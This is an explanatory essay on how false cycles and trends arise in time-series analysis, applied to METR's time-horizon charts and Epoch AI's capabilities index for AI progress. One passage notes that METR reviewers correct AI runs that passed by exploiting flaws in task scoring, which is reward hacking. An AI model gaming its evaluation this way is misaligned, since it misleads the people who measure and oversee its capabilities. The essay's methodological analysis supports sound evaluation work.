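# What false cycles and trends in science teach about extrapolating AI progress

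## From a series of measurements to a forecast: the basic ideas

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. Raup and Sepkoski (1984), in *Periodicity of extinctions in the geologic past*, plotted the share of marine animal families that died out in each geological stage of the last 250 million years, counted twelve peaks and drew a regular 26-million-year cycle above them. Counting 26 million years from the latest peak puts the next mass extinction about 15 million years away. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, plotted the length of software task that leading AI models complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continues, in under five years AI will be able to complete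 many software tasks that take skilled people a month. How far does either chart justify its forecast?

Both charts show a time series, a list of dated measurements of one quantity. The extinction series has 39 entries, one for each geological stage, a slice of the rock record that lasts 6.2 million years on average. The AI series grows by a point whenever METR, the Berkeley non-profit where Kwa and colleagues did their work, measures another AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, had 26 AI models to work with in October 2026. Both series are short by statistical standards. An analyst treats each entry as a pattern plus noise, where noise covers measurement errors and every influence the pattern leaves out. A forecast has to account for both, because the pattern gives the central value and the noise determines how far off it may be.

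### Growth on a logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth stays in fixed proportion to its size. In symbols, x(t) = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value, t is time and r is the growth rate. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + rt,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope r. A logarithmic axis has the same effect on the page. Equal distances along it stand for equal multiplications, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, growth faster than exponential bends upward, and growth that is tailing off flattens.

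The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double:

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

If a quantity grows tenfold in a year, its growth rate is r = ln 10 ≈ 2.303 per year, and its doubling time is T = 0.693 / 2.303 ≈ 0.30 years, or 3.6 months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

The same arithmetic turns a slope into a date. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% level for o3, an AI model that OpenAI released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. A working month is roughly 167 hours, which is 91 times as long, or six and a half doublings. These would take 46 months at seven months each, ending in early 2029, or 26 months at four months each, ending in mid-2027. The difference matters because Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. The wait is proportional to the doubling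 time, so a given percentage error in one causes the same percentage error in the other.

If every value in a series is too high by the same factor c, the line on a logarithmic axis moves up by ln c but keeps its slope, because ln(cx) = ln c + ln x. The doubling time therefore stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's estimates of how long people need for each task, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that nobody had finished. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the measured task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they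 are and the line would be less steep. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without further data from METR.

### White noise and random walks

How reliable a fitted line is depends on the kind of noise around it. In white noise, the errors are independent, so a reading that is too high doesn't help predict the next one. Repeated weighings on a shaky scale come close to this. Even white noise has a peak every three readings on average, because each reading has a one in three chance of being higher than both its neighbours.

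A random walk adds up such errors. Each value equals the previous value plus a fresh random step, so every shock stays in the series. If you toss a coin and move one pace forward for heads and one back for tails, your typical distance from the start after n tosses is √n paces, or about 10 paces after 100 tosses and 100 after 10,000. Such a series can wander in one direction long enough to look like a trend or half of a slow cycle, even though no toss favours either direction.

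The kind of noise in a chart of AI progress depends on what causes it. A batch of tasks that happens to suit one AI model raises only that model's point, as white noise would. A new training method that later models inherit raises every point after it, which is a step in a random walk. The AI series very likely contains some of each, and the mixture matters for forecasts. If the errors have a typical size of half a doubling and are white noise around a known line, a forecast is off by about half a doubling, however many years ahead it is. If they are instead yearly steps of a random walk, the forecast is typically off by half a doubling after one year, a full doubling after four years, and two doublings (a factor of four) after sixteen.

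Dependence between errors also reduces the evidence in a record. Suppose each reading keeps a share ρ of the previous reading's deviation from the average and adds some fresh noise. For estimating that average, n such readings give about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, so 100 readings with ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to about five. In the limiting case, a random walk with a steady drift, the best estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them, and the readings in between add nothing. Measuring the same ten years monthly instead of yearly therefore makes the chart look twelve times as well supported but doesn't improve the estimate of the drift.

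The problem also exists within single points. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, and an AI model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so about a thousand attempts per AI model give far fewer than a thousand independent results. METR's procedure therefore gives large families less weight.

### What a p-value means

Researchers who find a pattern usually ask whether noise could have produced it, and the standard tool for this is the p-value. The American Statistical Association defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). The specified model is usually a null hypothesis, which assumes that the effect under study is absent.

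A p-value depends on the null hypothesis used to calculate it. Raup and Sepkoski built theirs by shuffling. They put the 39 stages in random order, measured how closely a 26-million-year cycle matched the peaks of the shuffled series, and repeated this thousands of times. No shuffled series matched as well as the real one, which gave p < 0.0001. When they kept the stages in their true order and shuffled only the extinction figures, p rose to 0.0045. The fossils and the cycle were the same in both tests, but changing the null hypothesis raised the p-value by a factor of at least 45. A small p-value can therefore mean that the pattern is real or that the null hypothesis described the noise badly, for instance by treating a random walk as white noise.

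A finding with a p-value of 0.05 can have much more than a 5% chance of being a fluke, though the p-value is often misread as that chance. Suppose researchers test 100 suspected cycles, of which 10 are real. Their test detects 8 of the 10 real cycles and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other 90, or 4.5 on average. Of the 12.5 "significant" cycles, 4.5 are false, or 36%. This percentage depends on how many of the candidates were real to begin with, which the p-value doesn't measure. Wasserstein and Lazar add that a p-value near 0.05, taken alone, is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

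Their statement also warns that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. A trivial change of slope can produce a tiny p-value in a long, precise record, and a large change can miss the threshold in a record of two dozen points, so a high p-value in a short series is poor evidence that nothing changed. Wasserstein and Lazar also call for disclosure of every hypothesis explored and every analysis run, because the reader cannot interpret the best p-value without knowing how many others were computed. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

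### Overfitting and the choice between curves

An analyst searching among curves fits each one to the data by adjusting numbers called parameters, and every additional parameter allows a closer fit. Past some point, the fit improves because the curve is following the noise, a problem called overfitting.

Three points are enough to show how a closer fit can give a worse forecast. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in year zero and doubles every year, so that its base-2 logarithm is 0, 1 and 2 in the first three years. Small measurement errors change these readings to 0, 1.2 and 1.8. The best straight line misses each reading slightly and predicts 5.5 for year six, which is a value of about 45 against a true value of 64. A parabola, which has one more parameter, passes exactly through all three readings, but it then turns down and predicts −1.8 for year six, a value of about 0.3. The parabola fits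 perfectly in-sample, on the data used for the fit, but does far worse than the line out-of-sample, on data the fit has not seen.

Statisticians have three common ways of guarding against this. Two of them add a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data under the curve once its parameters have their best-fitting values. The curve with the lower score wins. AIC estimates how well each curve would predict new data of the same kind. BIC approximates how probable the data are under each type of curve when one averages over all the values its parameters might have had. In practice the difference lies in the penalty, which is 2 per parameter for AIC and ln n for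 BIC. Since ln n exceeds 2 from eight points upward, BIC is the stricter test for nearly every series of interest.

In an invented example, twenty measurements are plotted on a logarithmic axis. A straight line fitted to them has three parameters: a starting value, a slope and the size of the noise. Its squared errors add up to 2.00. A second curve adds a fourth parameter, a change of slope at a date fixed in advance, and its squared errors add up to 1.75. If the noise is white and follows the bell curve, −2 ln L equals n ln(S/n) + n(ln 2π + 1), where L is the maximized likelihood, n is the number of measurements and S is the sum of squared errors.

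| | Straight line | Line with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, k | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of squared errors, S | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| −2 ln L | 10.71 | 8.04 |
| AIC | 16.71 | 16.04 |
| BIC | 19.69 | 20.02 |

The bend removes an eighth of the squared error, which lowers −2 ln L by 2.67. That is more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's penalty of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the bend improves AIC but worsens BIC. Both margins are small, and analysts usually treat a gap of less than 2 as close to a tie. If the true trend were straight, noise alone would make a bend look at least this helpful in about 14 series out of 100. These results assume that the analyst chose the date of the bend without looking at the data.

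If we copy each of the twenty measurements, n doubles to 40 but we have no new information. The improvement in −2 ln L also doubles, to 5.34, while BIC's penalty rises only to ln 40 ≈ 3.69, so BIC now favours the bend. Real series seldom contain exact copies, but neighbouring points with shared errors are partial copies, and they push both criteria toward complicated curves in the same way.

Cross-validation tests a curve on data that was not used to fit it, so it needs no penalty formula. The analyst divides the data into, for example, five parts, fits each curve to four of them, scores its predictions on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. A curve that has followed the noise in four parts will usually predict the fifth badly. Nguyen and Fithian used five-part cross-validation on METR's data to compare ways of describing how an AI model's chance of success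 falls as tasks get longer. METR's original method fits a separate level and steepness for each AI model, which makes 52 parameters for 26 AI models. A variant gives all of them the same steepness and needs 27. The 52-parameter version always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well, but the 27-parameter version did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy in cross-validation. In earlier work for METR, curves that could bend separately for each AI model had failed to beat the version with a single steepness. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which has one bent shape for all the AI models, did beat it.

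Their result improves the individual points but doesn't test the trend through them, because the fits didn't use the release dates. Testing how well a curve forecasts requires holding back the latest points and predicting them from the earlier ones. Holding back a random fifth of the series mostly tests how well the curve fills gaps, and a missing point from 2024 is easy to estimate from points in 2023 and 2025.

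### The steps from measurement to forecast

Getting from a raw record to a forecast takes six steps, and a mistake at any step carries into the later ones. The analyst first turns the record into data points. Raup and Sepkoski started with a catalogue of about 3,500 families of marine animals and removed those that were still alive or had coarse or doubtful records, which left 567. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and converts each model's pattern of successes into a length of time.

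Analysts then process the measurements. Raup and Sepkoski divided the number of extinctions by the number of families then living. They chose not to divide by the length of each stage, because two published time scales gave very different lengths. Other analysts smooth a series with moving averages, or detrend it, meaning they subtract a fitted long-run trend and study the remainder. The next step is to search for a pattern, such as a cycle or a date when growth changed speed. Raup and Sepkoski tried every whole-number cycle length from 12 to 60 million years.

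The fourth step is to choose a curve. METR explains on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its measurements, that it chose an exponential over a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date) because the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. The fifth step is to extend the curve. This assumes that whatever produced the past measurements will keep working in the same way, which no fit to those measurements can show.

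The last step is to check the forecast against new data, and this is where the two charts differ most. Each newly measured AI model tests the AI trend, so new tests arrive within months. Nobody will observe the next peak of a 26-million-year cycle. Its proponents can only re-examine the same stretch of the past with better fossils or better dates. Raup and Sepkoski began to do this by repeating their analysis with the rival time scale. The 26-million-year cycle came out weaker, and they called the result "corroborative but not significant".

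## How AI capability becomes points on a chart

Nobody can count an AI model's capability the way Raup and Sepkoski counted extinct families in a catalogue. METR estimates it from test runs, and the research group Epoch AI estimates it from published test scores. Both organisations get their numbers by fitting curves, so each point on their charts contains fitting errors before anyone draws a trend through it.

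### From test runs to a time horizon

METR's test suite of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. In one of the hardest, described in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), a programmer needs about 30 hours to repair the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

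To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it against the clock. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and one in four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026), a note by one of the original METR paper's main authors, estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. The people who do the tasks are new to them, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and thinks a specialist doing similar work every day would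 be faster.

The AI model then attempts each task six to eight times, with software tools and a limit on how long it may work. METR's reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) and correct the scores of those runs.

METR summarises the passes and failures with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. It gives the probability p that the AI model succeeds at a task of length t:

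p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. Solving the equation for t gives the task length for any other probability:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), the 80% time horizon.

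Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours in METR's data and a slope of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours. On the same curve, it has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. If the slope were 1.2 with the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours. Two AI models at the same height on the chart can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

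The 50% mostly reflects a mix of tasks that an AI model reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AI models in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Eight runs on one task therefore give much less information about an AI model than single runs on eight different tasks.

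METR also reports a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. It repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and runs at random, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series, the estimate at release was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

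### How far a single point can move

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 and a half hours. On 3 March 2026 it corrected an error in its fitting code, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), a research note for METR, explains the error and tests how other reasonable modelling choices would have changed the estimate.

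The error was in the regularization, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. METR's code applied the penalty to the square of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. This hardly changes the 50% horizon of an AI model in the middle of the suite's range, because both easier and harder tasks constrain the curve. But an AI model that passes most of the suite has its 50% point close to the longest tasks, none of which exceeds 30 hours, and a shallower curve through the same results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The error had inflated the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to about a quarter, and those of earlier ones by less.

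The slope is still a problem after the correction, because a logistic curve reacts strongly to failures on very easy tasks. If the curve gives an AI model a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the penalty is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, ten times the penalty for a failure at even odds. A few careless failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 even though the changed results were better than the real ones.

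The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. When Barry left out the public ones, the horizons of most AI models changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four public machine-learning tasks caused nearly all of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 0–50% of its runs on each of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the AI model had memorised them. The likely explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 is very good at this type of task, and that a handful of tasks is enough to move the estimate by hours.

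The human times contain errors too. By comparing people who did the same task, Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Researchers' estimates are worse, with 80% falling within a factor of four. These errors push up the horizons of the strongest AI models, because the tasks listed as longest tend to be those whose times came out too high. Barry gauged the size of the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, recording how the horizon rose with the amount of error, and extending that relationship back to zero error. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is also an extrapolation, and Barry could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

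| Version of the calculation | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the correction of March 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

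Every figure in the table lies inside METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just. All of them are lower than METR's corrected estimate except the one that contains the error. The drop from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is a little more than one halving. If task length doubles every four to seven months, that delays the forecast date for reaching a given task length by five to eight months. The delay is modest, but the adjustments barely change the estimates for older AI models, so they also make the recent part of the trend less steep.

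METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises the time horizons by 28–47%.

METR's results changed when it replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with the current one. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then measured 14 AI models again. The models themselves had not changed, but according to METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend line since 2023 became steeper, and its doubling time shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

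### The ceiling

The tasks an AI model passes set the lower limit on its time horizon, and the tasks it fails set the upper limit. A model that passes nearly every task has few failures to set the upper limit, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that with one task more or less in the suite, METR might have measured eight or 20 hours instead of 14.5.

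METR has few long tasks, and it is less sure how long they take people. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. The other times are estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of up to four. If the estimates for long tasks are wrong in the same direction, the results for all AI models that reach this range would be too high or too low together. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could then have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the same reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) for not taking the 12-hour figure literally, though she still thought that Claude Opus 4.6 had made her forecasts for the year look far too cautious.

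In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but gave no precise figure. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those at shorter horizons. The chart now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview was the last model METR added using this suite.

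Extending the suite is expensive because METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do one. METR nevertheless published a new measurement, based on a wider set of tasks, on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and that the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new horizons, including that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week.

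The update also included tasks that no program can mark. METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, although they rated those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. AI models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The time horizon measures work with checkable answers, the kind AI developers can most easily train for, so it probably overstates how well AI models do work that needs judgement.

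When a chart joins the new points to the old ones, a bend where the two task suites meet could come from the change of tasks alone. Moving from 170 to 228 tasks shifted the results for individual AI models by up to 57%, and the later change of tasks was more radical.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal

A time horizon uses the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for how difficult the task is for an AI model. METR's logistic curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data.

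They used item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use for standardised tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. The probability that an AI model with ability a passes a task of difficulty θ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − βθ))

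with the same β for all AI models. Nguyen and Fithian then linked difficulty to human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined together, which they allowed to bend but never to fall. They also let tasks from one family share part of their difficulty, and allowed for the fact that repeated runs tend to agree.

The spline is close to a straight line for most of its length, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI models. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. If AI ability grew at a constant rate, horizons would rise quickly through this range, and a reader could mistake this for a burst of progress. The flat stretch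 matters most for models from the GPT-4 period, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to match METR's, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The straight-line assumption is good enough across the whole suite that METR's method recovers each AI model's ability well, even where it gets the conversion into minutes wrong. METR's chart therefore shows a sound trend in ability on these tasks, though the label of "four minutes" or "ten minutes" on a particular point is less reliable.

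Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth on METR's chart "entirely empirical" and write that "we do not challenge it here", but they warn that longer tasks need not follow the same straight line. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covers, and a logistic fit would not show it.

### Whether the method produces the straight line

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes a more serious charge, that an exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from METR's method. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, each additional task that a new AI model solves will push the horizon further along the same line. To support this, the post uses only the overall percentage of tasks each model passed, not which ones, along with a fixed slope of 0.7, and still gets the same exponential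 trend.

An idealised suite shows why the calculation works. Suppose its tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from one second to 2¹⁶ seconds (about 18 hours), and that an AI model passes every task up to its horizon and fails all longer ones. The axis covers 16 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon adds one sixteenth, or 6.25 percentage points, to the score. If a model's score rises by 6.25 points every seven months, its horizon doubles every seven months. One reader of the post gave the real scores as 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the idealised suite, the nine points between o3 and Opus 4.5 would be 1.44 doublings, a factor of 2.7. METR's horizon estimates for the two models at the time, 94 and 289 minutes, differ by a factor of 3.1. A sceptic could plot the scores instead and report that a year of heavy investment had raised them by nine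 percentage points.

A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend. Replacing it with a straight line for each AI model also gave an exponential trend, though with very wide error bars for the models the line fitted badly. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, with no assumption about the shape of the whole curve, and found a similar trend. The staff member's explanation, which agrees with the arithmetic above, is that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, AI models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate, and AI models find longer tasks harder fairly consistently.

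The spread of the tasks is METR's choice. The other two conditions are facts about AI models that could have turned out differently. If scores had stopped rising for a year, the horizons would have stopped rising too, whichever curve was used. If the time people need for a task had been unrelated to its difficulty for AI models, a horizon would have had no meaning. One commenter's example was a pocket calculator, which multiplies long numbers as reliably as short ones although people take much longer over them. Kwa reports a real case, a software benchmark on which the price of a job did not predict whether AI models succeeded at it. The charge of tautology is therefore wrong, but the exponential does come from METR's decision to measure in hours, which turns a steady rise in scores into exponential growth. That decision has a justification, since people measure and pay for work in hours.

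The post's complaint about the number of tasks is stronger. For most of 2025 the best AI models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, whose topics were public and which AI developers were training for anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Its horizon was 59 minutes. The post suggests that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, that decision lowered the point on the chart considerably. A co-author of METR's original paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons why people read too much into time horizons.

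Kwa describes another source of bias. Like most people who build benchmarks, METR's staff mostly write tasks that current AI models cannot do but might manage within one or two years. Suites therefore include few tasks that are likely to stay out of reach for longer, which may make progress look smoother and faster than it is over the full range of work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR can measure only the AI models that it runs on its own tasks. Epoch AI instead combines scores from many existing tests into a single number for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long trends because AI models soon get nearly everything right. On one widely used exam, the best score was 44% in 2020. Since 2024, the best scores have stayed between 88% and 93%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Scores from different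 benchmarks also cannot be compared directly, since 60% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 20% on a hard one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each AI model m has a capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The predicted score is 50% when an AI model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With capability C = 2.5, difficulty D = 2 and slope α = 4, the exponent is −2 and the predicted score is 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring all the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

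The data covered 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. The method can still compare two AI models with no benchmark in common, by using other models that share benchmarks with each of them. To ensure enough overlap, the researchers dropped every AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The index that Epoch AI now publishes uses 41 benchmarks.

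All the values come from one fit, so new data can change an AI model's ECI even if nobody has tested it again, as Epoch AI warns. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, since few AI models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Some of the scores come from the developers' own reports, which may show an AI model at its best, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

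A single number also leaves out specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. The predictions still matched well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81.

The data don't determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose them. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the difference C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. If we double all capabilities and difficulties and halve all slopes, α(C − D) also stays the same. Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.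 Saying that GPT-5 is 15% more capable would be meaningless, because subtracting 120 from every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well and make GPT-5 three times as capable.

The choice of scale even decides whether progress looks linear or exponential. Ho and colleagues found that the best AI models improved by about 0.55 units a year, along a roughly straight line. Now define a new capability x = e^C and a new difficulty d = e^D. The formula for the score becomes

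score = x^α / (x^α + d^α)

and gives exactly the same prediction for every AI model on every benchmark. But a quantity that rises by 0.55 a year in C is multiplied by e^0.55 ≈ 1.73 a year in x, so capability now grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 15 months. If we first double the units of C, which is equally allowed, the doubling time becomes 7.6 months. All of these descriptions fit the 1,324 scores equally well.

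METR's curve has the same form as this second formula, with the time horizon h in place of x and the task length t in place of d. METR measures t separately from the test results, in human working time, so the scale can't be chosen arbitrarily. The ECI has no such fixed scale, but it covers a much wider range of tests. Ho and colleagues compared AI models that had both an ECI score and a time horizon, and found that the ECI score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

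Epoch AI advises readers to ignore absolute values and compare differences, so that a line that becomes twice as steep means progress has become twice as fast. This interpretation still holds if the scale's unit changes or a constant is added, but it requires a 10-point step to mean the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Gregory Lewis disputes that requirement in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because psychologists construct the scale that way. He also argues that benchmark makers write their tests with current AI models in mind, so changes in the tests could show up as changes in progress. Progress appears to speed up in 2024 on both the ECI and the time horizon, and Lewis suggests that an error common to both measures could explain this.

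## Averaging and detrending: Kondratiev's fifty-year waves

Smoothing and detrending a series both affect the pattern an analyst finds in it. The best-known example is the fifty-year wave that Nikolai Kondratiev, director of the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, reported in the 1920s in the prices and output of the leading capitalist economies.

### What Kondratiev did

Kondratiev collected 25 series: eight English, ten French, four American, one German and two for the whole world. They covered wholesale prices, bond prices, wages, foreign trade, bank deposits, and the production or consumption of coal, iron and lead. The longest began around 1780, and most ended between 1913 and 1925. Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, repeated his calculations with the original data.

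For 13 of the series, Kondratiev published a fitted trend that depended only on time. Some trends were straight lines and others were parabolas or cubic curves. For English wholesale prices, with the average of 1901–1910 set at 100, the trend was

P(t) = 139.00 − 1.113t − 0.0028t² + 0.00020t³.

Kondratiev subtracted the trend and replaced each year's remainder with the average remainder over the nine years centered on it. Ordinary business cycles last between seven and eleven years, so a nine-year average mostly cancels them. The smoothed remainders rose and fell slowly, and he concluded that capitalist economies go through long waves of about 50 years. He thought that wars, inventions and gold discoveries were largely consequences of the waves.

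A moving average affects cycles differently depending on their length. Its gain is the factor by which it multiplies the height of a cycle. For a cycle of P years, with ω = 2π/P, the gain of a nine-year average is

|sin(9ω/2) / (9 sin(ω/2))|.

Kondratiev's nine-year moving average preserves 0.95 of the amplitude of a 50-year cycle, none of a nine-year cycle and 0.11 of a five-year cycle. It therefore largely removed business cycles and left a 50-year wave almost intact, as he intended. But it would also preserve any other slow movement, whatever the cause.

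Kondratiev read his published turning points mostly off the highest and lowest values of the raw series, not off the smoothed remainders. For English prices he gave troughs in 1789, 1849 and 1896 and peaks in 1814, 1873 and 1920. When Hecht refitted the trend and smoothed the remainders, the 1814 peak moved to 1803 and the 1849 trough to 1830. The later dates hardly changed.

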